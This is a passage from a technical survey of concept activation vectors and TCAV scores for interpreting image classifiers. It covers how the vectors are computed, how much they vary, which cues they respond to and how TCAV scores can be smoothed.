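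They tried this with 256 concepts on photographs of objects, and measured overlap as the root mean square of the cosine similarities between the directions of different concepts. On the same image representations, the overlap was 0.171 with differences of means and 0.111 with joint regression. They then trained a small additional network to push the directions further apart, which lowered the overlap to 0.057. But this step changes the representation, so the vectors no longer describe the original network.

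One drawback of joint regression is that it needs a label for every concept on every image. Zhou and Gerych got their labels from a language model that can process images, and that model makes mistakes. Joint regression also controls only for labelled concepts, so a vector for "red" can still include shininess if nobody labelled "shiny". Removing the overlap can also make a concept harder to detect, because the concepts that usually appear with it help to predict it. On unseen images, differences of means ranked an image with the concept above one without it 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the full method.

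### Relative vectors

Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar vectors because both vectors encode hair. A relative vector contrasts two concepts by using examples of the second as the non-concept set. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes the relative vector as pointing from the activations of one concept to those of the other. An image's position along this direction shows which of the two concepts it resembles more.

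With differences of means, the arithmetic is simple. If both concepts had the same random images as their non-concept set, subtracting one difference from the other removes the random images:

(m_brown − m_random) − (m_black − m_random) = m_brown − m_black

Anything that the brown-haired and black-haired examples have in common also cancels out. The contrast can involve more than two concepts. In many of their experiments, Kim and colleagues compared striped textures with a combined set of dotted and meshed ones. Similarly, for each concept they mapped, Elisha and colleagues built the non-concept set from image regions that show the other concepts.

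A relative vector supports a narrower conclusion than an ordinary one. If moving towards "striped" and away from "dotted" raises the zebra score, stripes may raise it, dots may lower it, or both may be true. The vector's name should therefore include both concepts.

### Concepts that no single direction captures

All these methods assume that one direction can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give an example where this fails. Tigers and zebras have stripes, while lions and cows don't. Suppose tigers produce activations near (0, 0), zebras near (4, 4), lions near (4, 0) and cows near (0, 4). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so a network could classify them all correctly. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The difference of means also fails, because both means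 are (2, 2) and their difference is zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar represent such a concept as a region of activation space. They use a kernel κ, a function that is large for two nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept density at a point h is the average of κ between h and the concept examples, minus the average of κ between h and the non-concept examples. With the kernel exp(−d²/16), where d is the distance between two points, the density is 0.20 at the tigers' and zebras' corners and −0.20 at the other two. The region for "striped" therefore consists of two separate patches. In practice, they draw its boundary with a support vector classifier that uses the same kernel, which avoids comparing each new point with every example.

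A region has no single direction along which to compute a slope, so Crabbé and van der Schaar report the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region, which they call the TCAR score. A score of 1 for zebras and stripes means that all the zebra inputs fall inside the stripes region. This is evidence that stripes can be decoded from the layer, not that the model uses them to predict zebras.

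It is unclear how often the extra flexibility is necessary. Four clusters can make a linear classifier fail in this way only if their centres lie nearly in one plane, and real layers have thousands of dimensions. Still, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that regions described the concepts in their networks substantially more accurately than linear classifiers did. Regions also take longer to compute. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that their computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples, while that of vectors grows in proportion to it.

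Some methods represent a concept as a subspace with several dimensions, which is a compromise between a single direction and a region. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, includes such methods. One way to find the subspace is to collect many difference vectors and keep the few directions that account for most of them.

### How much the vector varies

Two analysts with the same concept examples will usually draw different random images and get different vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this on eight image networks. For each of 48 texture concepts, they kept 60 concept images fixed and drew a new set of 60 random images 30 times. The average cosine similarity between FastCAV vectors for the same concept ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 across the networks. For support vector machines, which were too slow to finish on one of the networks, it ranged from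 0.22 to 0.45. The two methods detected concepts about equally well on held-out images, and FastCAV was 46 times faster on average.

FastCAV's advantage comes partly from the design of this test, because the concept images stayed the same and only the mean of the random images could change. Training the support vector machines also introduced randomness of its own. Even so, if new random images alone can lower the similarity to 0.3, sampling noise may account for much of the disagreement that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between vectors from two probe datasets.

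Using more random examples makes the vector steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau define the vector's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries, and prove that, under mild conditions, it falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. For the difference of means, this follows from basic statistics, since the concept mean is fixed and the variance of an average of N independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by N. Proving it for logistic regression and support vector machines was harder. They confirmed the result on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, using between 10 and 300 random examples.

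However, this result treats the concept examples as fixed. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random and find that the covariance of the difference of means is

Σ₋/n₋ + Σ₊/n₊

where Σ₋ and Σ₊ describe the spread of the two kinds of activations, and n₋ and n₊ are the numbers of examples. Suppose both kinds are equally spread out and there are 50 examples of each. Going from 50 to 500 random images removes 45% of the variance, but even an unlimited supply would remove only 50%. The rest comes from the concept images, which are the expensive ones to label.

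A steadier concept vector may not make the TCAV score steadier, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of a sensitivity near zero.

### What the non-concept examples decide

On average, the difference of means equals the true mean for the concept minus the true mean for the source of the non-concept examples. A large sample estimates this difference precisely, but more examples from an unsuitable source will not correct the vector. For instance, if the non-concept examples are random noise, a vector for "blue" may partly represent the difference between any photograph and noise. Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of non-concept images could also substantially change what a vector meant in a melanoma classifier.

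The choice of non-concept set can reverse a result. Suppose a class score has the gradient (4, −5) in the two-dimensional example from the start of this section. With the first non-concept set, the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the conceptual sensitivity is −1.6. With the second, the vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the sensitivity is 0.2. The concept now seems to raise the score instead of lowering it, although the model and the concept examples are the same.

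Schnoor and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this dependence. In an experiment on an image classifier, they manipulated a concept vector so that the sensitivities of several classes moved towards signs they had chosen in advance. They worked directly with activations and present this as a worst case, so it is unclear how easily someone could get the same effect with a plausible set of photographs. But an explanation is hard to check if it doesn't specify its non-concept examples. Repeating the analysis with a second, independently chosen set would reveal some of the problem.

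### Choosing the examples and the layer

Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, because the vectors in their tests stayed accurate above that number. The number needed varies with the concept and the task, and about 20 labels were enough in Cai and colleagues' pathology tool. Random images are easy to collect, so it makes sense to use many more of them than concept examples and compute the vector as a difference of means. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this combination when the vector itself has to be stable, but they warn that the number of images needed depends on the layer and the implementation. For a stable TCAV score, they prefer to average over several vectors, each computed from a smaller sample. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) instead recommend computing a single vector from all the examples and using a smoother score.

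Accuracy is misleading when the two sets differ greatly in size. With 60 concept images and 6,000 random ones, a classifier that labels every image "random" is right 99% of the time. Accuracy should be measured on a balanced set of images that were not used to compute the vector. Held-out images matter because a layer usually has far more dimensions than there are examples, so a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets, including two sets of random images.

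The examples should differ in everything except the concept. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) points out that an analyst could define "red" with patches of colour or with red objects, and recommends keeping the classes balanced within the concept set. If most of the red images were fire engines, the vector could represent fire engines instead of red. For the non-concept set, images from the model's domain are usually a better starting point than noise or unrelated photographs, because they share the background features that the subtraction should remove.

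The right layer depends on the concept. Abstract concepts are usually easier to find in later layers, but textures vary more. Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked texture concepts by how early and how well a ResNet50 learned to represent them during training. "Wave" ranked first in the first of the network's four blocks but 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

A concept vector from one layer also can't replace a vector from another. Nicolson and colleagues found that adding a concept's vector in an early layer generally cannot have the same effect, for every input, as adding its vector in a later one, because the steps between layers are not linear. For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero, so raising a value from −3 to −2 changes nothing in later layers, while raising it from 2 to 3 does. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for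 several layers, since a concept may matter in one and not in another.

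## Checking which cues a concept vector responds to

An analyst can compute a vector from any two sets of images and then chooses its name, so the name is a hypothesis about what separated the two sets. Most photographs of cars also show a road, so a vector called "car" may respond partly to roads. Other vectors may respond to a colour or a position in the picture.

According to *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), researchers seldom check which cues a concept vector responds to. They have to study a pattern discovered by an algorithm before they can name it, but a vector learned from labelled examples already has a name.

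### Accuracy on held-out images

The simplest check is to measure how well the vector detects the concept in images that weren't used to compute it. Low accuracy suggests that the layer doesn't encode the concept, or that no single direction captures it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed vectors for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet50, using 50 images with each object and 50 without. Their linear classifiers separated the training images perfectly for all 148, but their average accuracy on held-out images was 81%.

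High accuracy doesn't confirm that a vector represents the concept it is named after either, because the held-out photographs of cars usually show roads too. The researchers demonstrated this by deliberately training classifiers on the wrong images. For "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier, ran it on images without horses and collected 50 that it mislabelled as horses. They then trained another classifier to separate these 50 from other images without horses. Across all 148 objects, classifiers trained this way, without any examples of the object, still detected it with 74% accuracy. Their vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 to the ordinary ones, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

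These numbers probably overstate the problem. The researchers chose the 50 images because they scored highly on the ordinary vector, so the new vector would tend to point in a similar direction whatever the images showed. Some of the shared cues may also be reasonable, such as a cow's four legs and coat. The paper counts any predictive cue as spurious if an animal could be a horse without it. But if a classifier can reach 74% accuracy without seeing the concept, 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

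### Comparison with random sets

A vector computed from two random sets of images can get a high importance score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the concept's vector with new random images, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but this test removed it. Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of vectors computed from two random sets, because the baseline is not always exactly 0.5.

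The comparison detects vectors that represent nothing in particular, but it can't detect a wrong name, because a vector named "car" that mostly represents roads will behave just as consistently as one that represents cars.

### Sorting new images

To see what a concept vector represents, an analyst can take images that weren't used to compute it and rank them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the vector. The analyst then looks at the images at the top and bottom of the ranking.

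Kim and colleagues computed a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three pictures all showed pinstripes, perhaps because executives often wear them on suits and ties. They also used a vector for "model women" to sort pictures of neckties, and the top three all showed women wearing them. If an explanation listed "CEO" as raising a prediction, the pinstripe result would be a reason to check whether a suit would also have raised it.

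Sorting images can reveal only cues that vary among them. If every car in the collection stands on a road, the ranking can't show whether the vector responds to the car or the road. The top few images may also be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at some from the middle of the ranking. People who know the vector's name may see what they expect, so it can help to hide the name and ask someone to supply one, as in a test where a pathologist was given unlabelled vectors.

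### Synthesising an image, or mapping the score

Activation maximisation creates a new image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the activations more similar to the concept vector. Without constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise, so the software usually rotates, rescales and crops the image between steps. Kim and colleagues obtained recognisable patterns for knitted fabric, corgis and Siberian huskies.

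The method can reveal that a vector responds to a background nobody thought to vary. In the synthetic images of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the ordinary vector for "boat" produced images of water, "horse" produced grass or hay, and "car" produced roads and vegetation. Vectors computed as a difference of means usually gave indistinguishable images, so using them instead of a classifier's vectors doesn't solve this problem. But the images are hard to interpret. The paper cites experiments in which synthetic images helped people little more than natural ones, and others in which networks processed the two kinds differently.

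A map can reveal cues that both methods miss. The classifier's score for an image is a sum over the positions in the layer's grid, so software can colour each part of the image by how much it contributes to the score. For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the picture. The researchers suspect that the classifier uses the corner to tell whether a photograph was taken outdoors, perhaps by detecting sky, although a real sky detector should have highlighted the whole sky.

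### Separating the concept from its companion

The most direct check uses images in which the concept and its usual companion come apart. For "car", these would include cars in showrooms and empty roads. Suppose the average scores along the vector were as follows:

| | Road | No road |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 2 |
| No car | 5 | 1 |

Suppose images with neither a car nor a road have an average score of 1 on a "car" concept vector, and that a car adds 1 to the score and a road adds 4. In a collection where cars always appear with roads and other images have neither, the averages would be 6 and 1, and the vector would look like an excellent car detector. Testing it on cars without roads and roads without cars would show that it responds more to roads, but the analyst must already suspect roads and must find or create those images.

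Nicolson and colleagues made such control possible with Elements, a dataset of computer-generated pictures. Each picture contains four objects, and researchers can set each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures. Its classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", so a network can classify the pictures accurately only if it uses the right concepts. Their network reached 99.98% validation accuracy. They used the dataset and a ResNet50 trained on photographs to study three ways a vector can fail to match the concept it is named after.

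### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled if it also gives higher scores to images with a second concept than to images without it. They trained networks on three versions of a simpler Elements dataset, with three colours and four shapes, and measured the cosine similarity between vectors for different concepts. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was, and the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept. Even the weaker association in the second version made "red" appear important for the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour.

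The vectors for colours that exclude each other had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". This effect was weaker in the standard dataset, which has more colours.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how much of the entanglement comes from the network. The example pictures followed the same rules as the training pictures, so once only triangles could be red, every example of "red" showed triangles. A vector computed from them would point partly towards "triangle" even if the network encoded the two separately. Nicolson and colleagues also found that pictures of triangles scored above random pictures on the "red" vector. But a perfect detector of red would have given the same result, because the pictures of triangles contained more red than the random ones, so green triangles would have been a better test.

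### Position in the image

When a layer's activations form a stack of grids, a concept vector has a separate set of entries for each grid position. Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of each set, which they call the spatial norm. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the importance score. When their example pictures showed red objects only on the left, the norms were high on the left. They found a similar pattern with photographs in which they had greyed out the middle or the edges.

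When the concept could appear anywhere, the norms, averaged over 30 vectors computed with different random images, were uniform across positions. Each vector still had its own pattern of stronger and weaker positions, so the choice of random images alone can make a single vector depend on position.

This dependence can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high importance scores, but the scores for the right-hand vectors often didn't differ significantly from random. The network's sensitivity to stripes therefore depended on their location, which an ordinary "striped" vector would not show.

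If position shouldn't matter, an analyst can give each grid in the stack one weight for all its positions. In the ResNet50 layer with 100,352 activations, this leaves 2,048 weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that such vectors for "building" were much less likely to respond to the corner of the picture. They also trained vectors to match outlines of the object, penalising activations outside the outline. These vectors responded less to backgrounds, and the two changes generally brought vectors closer to their intended concepts. However, the outlines take work to draw, and the new "car" vector tended to respond to shiny metal rather than roads, so it still didn't isolate the concept of a car. Ignoring position would also be a mistake for a concept that depends on it, such as "dark corners".

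### Different layers, different vectors

To test whether a concept's vectors in two layers have the same effect, Nicolson and colleagues check whether

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are an image's activations in the earlier and later layers, v₁ and v₂ are the concept's vectors in those layers, and f is the part of the network between them. The consistency error is the length of the difference between the two sides. They proved that this error can be zero for every input only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at steps of v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have that form.

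In the ResNet50, the error for "striped" was smaller than for random vectors, so the vectors in different layers had something in common. The researchers then searched for the v₂ that would minimise the error, but even that vector didn't bring it to zero. Synthetic images suggest what changes between layers, as the "car" vector produced box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones.

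These differences can reverse an explanation. In the Elements network, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although classifiers detected every shape with more than 93% accuracy in both layers. In the ResNet50, stripes appeared to raise the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but to have no effect in earlier layers.

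To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers where a concept's TCAV score was above the random baseline and those where it was below. Their agreement score is 1 if all the layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 over 690 pairs of concept and class in Elements, and 0.868 over 96 pairs in the ResNet50. Even splits were rare (5.5% of pairs in Elements and 2.1% in the ResNet50), but 23% and 14% of pairs scored 0.5 or less. With eight layers, such a score means that at least two were on the opposite side from the rest, which an analyst who tested only one layer would not see.

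### Plausible scores from doubtful vectors

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a melanoma classifier. They used 12 concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, that experts had labelled in images of skin lesions. They also added labels for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which might act as shortcuts.

With random images as the non-concept set, classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images the experts had labelled "absent", accuracy rose to 60% to 75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 to "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarity to everything else. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful importance scores.

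The low accuracy is good evidence for that conclusion, but the similarity is less convincing. Both vectors contrast lesions that have vascular structures with lesions that don't, so they should share a component for vascular structures in general. A relative vector between the two concepts would remove that component.

Nothing in the importance scores indicated a problem. Many scores agreed across layers, and the concepts for irregular or atypical features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, so someone who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the model classifies lesions the way a doctor does.

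The vectors for the possible shortcuts were more accurate, at 80% to 90%, but "dark borders" had high spatial norms only at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier more accurate but barely changed the norms. The result for "ruler" remained inconclusive because the concept appeared to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another.

### When entanglement is correct

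Concept vectors can be similar because the concepts themselves are related. The sky is often blue, so a network that recognises skies may well encode "sky" and "blue" in similar directions, and vectors that reflect this describe the network correctly. In the ResNet50 that Nicolson and colleagues studied, the vectors closest to "field" were "grass" and "earth", which also makes sense. The vector for "sidewalk" was close to "road", as expected, but also to "hedge". Many of the example photographs of hedges happened to show a path or road, so this similarity may be due more to the photographs than to the network.

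One way to find out where the similarity comes from is to recompute the vector from examples that break the association. For "blue", these could include blue cars and walls as well as skies. If the similarity to "sky" disappears, it came from the examples, and the original vector misrepresented the network. If it remains, the network probably encodes the two together. The vector is then accurate, but the name "blue" is too narrow, and it can't show that blue matters independently of sky. Rane and colleagues warn that a concept the model never used can seem important for this reason.

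An analyst can compute the vector for a suspected shortcut using examples from a single class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends this because the vector otherwise also responds to real features of the class that usually appear with the shortcut. For the synthetic microscope lens in melanoma images, for example, an analyst would compare melanomas with and without the lens. This requires no new method, but it doesn't work if every melanoma image has a lens.

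### Forcing vectors apart

Another approach keeps the examples and changes the vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. "Beard" and "necktie" have similar vectors there because both appear mostly on men. The method adjusts all the vectors together to minimise

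L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit the labelled examples. Each row of C is one concept's vector, so CCᵀ lists the cosine similarities between all pairs, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and α sets the weight of that term.

The vectors ended up almost exactly at right angles to each other, and their average ability to detect the concepts fell only slightly. Detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". A small α raised the average above its starting value, while a very large α produced vectors that were at right angles but no longer detected the concepts.

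The separated vectors also worked better for editing. Adding the original "necktie" vector to an image generator's activations gave people moustaches and glasses as well as ties, while the new vector added mostly the tie. In another test, the researchers put timestamps on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and white boxes on half of the timestamped photographs and 10% of the rest. To try to stop the resulting classifier from using the timestamp, they removed the timestamp vector from its activations. Removing the original vector improved accuracy slightly on timestamped images but reduced it sharply on clean ones, whereas the classifier did well on both when they removed the new vector.

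That is good evidence that right angles suit timestamps and boxes, which are unrelated, but it is less clear that they are correct for related concepts. Suppose a beard shifts a network's activations by (1, 0) and a moustache shifts them by (0.6, 0.8). Requiring a right angle while keeping the beard vector fixed changes the moustache vector to (0, 1). For a class score with gradient (1, 0), the conceptual sensitivity to moustaches would then fall from 0.6 to 0, even though a moustache raises the score. The joint regression of Zhou and Gerych avoids this because it holds the other labels constant without requiring right angles.

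### Aligning vectors across layers

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to remove the disagreement between layers. The method compresses a concept's vectors from all the layers to the same length, trains a network to align them, and combines them into one global vector. It then translates the global vector back into each layer to compute TCAV scores.

The scores varied much less across layers. For "dotted" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019. The global vectors were also harder to manipulate. When the researchers altered the example images of "dotted" to make the concept seem important for zebras, its score in one layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with ordinary vectors, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the global one.

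However, steadier scores are not necessarily more accurate. The training directly penalises differences between the layers' scores, so we would expect those differences to shrink. Some mean scores also changed. In GoogLeNet, the mean for "zigzagged" and "zebra" fell from 0.647 to 0.503, and in another network the mean for "cobwebbed" and "spider web" rose from 0.644 to 0.784. If a concept affects the output differently in different layers, as the results of Nicolson and colleagues suggest, the global vector hides that difference. Separate vectors for several layers show it, though they are harder to summarise.

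## Measuring how much a concept matters to a prediction

A vector can respond only to stripes even if stripes don't affect the model's zebra score. To test whether they do, Kim and colleagues measure how the score changes when an input's activations move slightly along the vector. Other researchers have measured how much of a model's accuracy a list of concepts can recover, fitted regressions to the model's output, or tracked the score over larger changes in the activations. These measures can rank the same concepts differently.

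### From a slope to a TCAV score

Let a be an input's activations in the chosen layer, v a concept vector of length 1, and g the part of the network that turns the activations into a class's logit. A small step of length ε along the vector changes the activations to a + εv. The conceptual sensitivity S is the change in the logit per unit of distance as the step shrinks towards zero:

S = lim (ε → 0) [g(a + εv) − g(a)] / ε = ∇g(a) · v

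Here ∇g(a) is the gradient of the logit. The two expressions are equal because a tiny step moves each activation by ε times its entry in v, which changes the logit by that amount times the slope for that activation. Adding up these changes and dividing by ε gives the dot product.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the zebra logit is their product. The slope for each activation is the value of the other one, so a photograph with activations (1, 2) has the gradient (2, 1). With the stripes vector (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. To check this, take a step of length 0.01 along the stripes vector. The activations move to (1.006, 2.008) and the logit rises from 2 to about 2.02, which is about 2.0 per unit of distance.

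The TCAV score summarises these slopes over a class:

TCAV score = (number of the class's inputs with S > 0) / (number of the class's inputs)

A score of 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class score for every input, and a score of 0 means that it raises the class score for none of them. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

The score ignores the size of each sensitivity. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains that counting signs avoids having to decide what counts as a large sensitivity, which nobody knows in advance. But a concept that raises the zebra logit for every zebra image by 0.001 per step scores 1.0, while one that raises it by 10 per step for 60% of the images and leaves the rest unchanged scores only 0.6. The score treats zero sensitivity the same as negative sensitivity.

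In some layers, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this for layers where only a weighted sum separates the activations from the logits, as in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50. The gradient is the same list of weights w for every input, so every input has the same sensitivity, w · v. The score is 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise.

Aslam and colleagues use this result to save time by computing one dot product instead of a separate gradient for every input. They also suggest using the second-to-last layer's score for the few layers before it. In their tests, agreement between these layers (one minus the average difference between their TCAV scores) was mostly above 0.75, which still allows an average difference of up to 0.25. For the second-to-last layer itself, w · v is more informative than the TCAV score because it also gives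 the size of the effect.

In practice, TCAV scores are often exactly 0 or 1, and an analyst can't use them to rank concepts that all score 1. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) applied the TCAV function from Captum, an open-source library, to 13 classifiers with its default settings, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

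### Comparing the score with chance

As described earlier, Kim and colleagues rule out chance results by recomputing the vector with new random images, typically 500 times. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5:

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here m is the mean of the scores, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of runs. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the p-value threshold a concept must meet.

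This test measures consistency rather than importance. Suppose a concept's scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 runs, t is 0.9 and the result is not significant, but with 500 runs, t is 4.5 and the result is highly significant. In both cases, the concept raises the class score for only about half of the inputs.

According to Schrouff and colleagues, the code that Kim and colleagues released compares a concept's scores with those of vectors computed from random images, while Kim's paper compares them with 0.5. The two comparisons can disagree. If the gradient is zero for a tenth of the inputs, those inputs never count as positive, so the scores of random vectors will average about 0.45. With enough runs, that average would differ significantly from 0.5, and random vectors would count as important under the paper's test.

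Schrouff and colleagues add a check on the vector itself. They shuffle the concept and non-concept labels, recompute the vector, and keep the original only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions classify unseen images at least as well.

### Fire engines, aprons and diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to the widely used image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many of the results were unsurprising. Red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". For "dumbbell", arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This fits earlier work by other researchers, whose synthetic image of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

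Other results suggested social biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network was trained to recognise gender or race. The effect of race was stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas stripes affected "zebra" in earlier layers.

The apron result means that moving the activations of apron photographs towards "female" usually raises the apron score. It doesn't show how much the score rises or whether the network misses aprons on men. An analyst could check the second by comparing the network's accuracy on photographs of men and women wearing aprons.

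One medical application of TCAV examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The model assigns a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant concept had a low one. For level 1, microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, correctly had a high score, but so did HMA, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe level.

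Kim and colleagues connect this to the model's frequent error of grading level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give HMA less weight at level 1. The connection is plausible, but a high TCAV score for level 1 means only that HMA raises the level 1 logit. To cause the error, HMA would have to raise the level 2 logit even more, which the level 1 score doesn't measure.

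*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2024) found a similar pattern in another model, which graded 81% of test images correctly. The study tested six kinds of lesion. It computed each vector from 45 images with the lesion and 45 without it, balanced the other lesions between the two sets, and repeated the analysis with 20 sets of images without the lesion. Microaneurysms ranked highest for level 1, which agrees with the diagnostic criteria. But IRMA, a blood vessel abnormality that doctors associate mainly with level 3, ranked highest for level 2.

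In both studies, a sign of severe disease seemed to matter to predictions of a milder grade. The models may have confused neighbouring grades, but severe lesions tend to occur together, so the vectors may also represent other lesions. The balanced examples make the second explanation less likely for the second study, although all of its IRMA images came from a single dataset that had only 159.

### How a small change in the vector flips the votes

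The TCAV score treats each input as one yes-or-no vote, so it can change abruptly. The earlier section on computing vectors gave an example in which two non-concept sets produced the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 16 degrees apart. These are the sensitivities of five zebra photographs along each vector:

| Gradient of the zebra logit | Along (0.6, 0.8) | Along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
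| (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Mean sensitivity** | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **TCAV score** | 0.6 | 1.0 |

No sensitivity changes by more than 0.4, but the TCAV score rises from 0.6 to 1.0. The entire increase comes from the last two photographs, because their sensitivities are close to zero and change sign.

Adding random examples makes the concept vector steadier, but it may not make the TCAV score much steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often levels off, which they attribute to borderline inputs. If an input's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its estimated sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, however precise the vector is. If the true sensitivity is small but not zero, the sign of the estimate eventually settles, but this may take far more than 300 random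 examples, the most they used.

One remedy is to ignore small sensitivities. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) does this with a variant called Robust TCAV, which it applies to models that predict where species live. Its threshold is 0.05. In the zebra example, that threshold would change neither score, while a threshold of 0.25 would give both vectors a score of 0.6. The right threshold therefore depends on the scale of the sensitivities, which varies between layers and models. The abrupt change in how sensitivities are counted also remains, but occurs at the threshold instead of at zero.

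### Replacing votes with probabilities

*α-TCAV*, by Schnoor and colleagues, replaces each vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost a full vote, but one near zero counts as about half a vote. With α = 1, the five zebras' votes average 0.67 along the first vector and 0.73 along the second.

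The number α sets how sharply the function rises. When α is close to zero, every input counts as 0.5, and as α grows, the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score. Schnoor and colleagues derive a value for it from the sampling error of the vector. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the vector's entries over repeated samples, the standard deviation of an input's sensitivity is

τ = √(∇gᵀ Σ ∇g)

Setting α = 1/τ separately for each input gives Φ(S/τ). This is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if the sampling error is normally distributed and all of its possible values were equally plausible beforehand. The class score is the average of these probabilities.

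In the zebra example, suppose each entry of the vector varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the gradient (1, −1), τ is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. A sensitivity of −0.2 counts as Φ(−0.71) = 0.24, and a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as 0.76. The other three photographs count as almost exactly 1. The class score is 0.70 for the first vector and 0.90 for the second, so the jump is half as large as before. A more precise vector would make the calibrated score jump more, because there would be better evidence that the sign had really changed.

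While Wenkmann and Garreau prefer to average the scores of several vectors from smaller batches, smoothing allows Schnoor and colleagues to use one vector computed from all the examples. Their formulas make it possible to compare the options. Suppose one input has a true sensitivity of 0.05, and an estimate from N examples has a standard deviation of 1/√N. With 400 examples, the results are:

| Method | Average score | Variance |
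|---|---|---|
| One vector, yes-or-no vote | 0.84 | 0.133 |
| Five vectors from 80 examples each, votes averaged | 0.67 | 0.044 |
| One vector, α = 1/(2τ) | 0.67 | 0.027 |
| One vector, α = 1/τ | 0.76 | 0.056 |

Splitting the data makes the score steadier but pulls it towards 0.5, because each vector is noisier. Schnoor and colleagues prove that a smaller α, which is 1/(2τ) for five batches, gives the same average score as splitting, with no more variance. Averaging improves on a single set of yes-or-no votes, as Wenkmann and Garreau say, but smoothing can achieve the same thing with less noise. Smoothing requires an estimate of Σ, which may be difficult to get in a layer with 100,000 activations.

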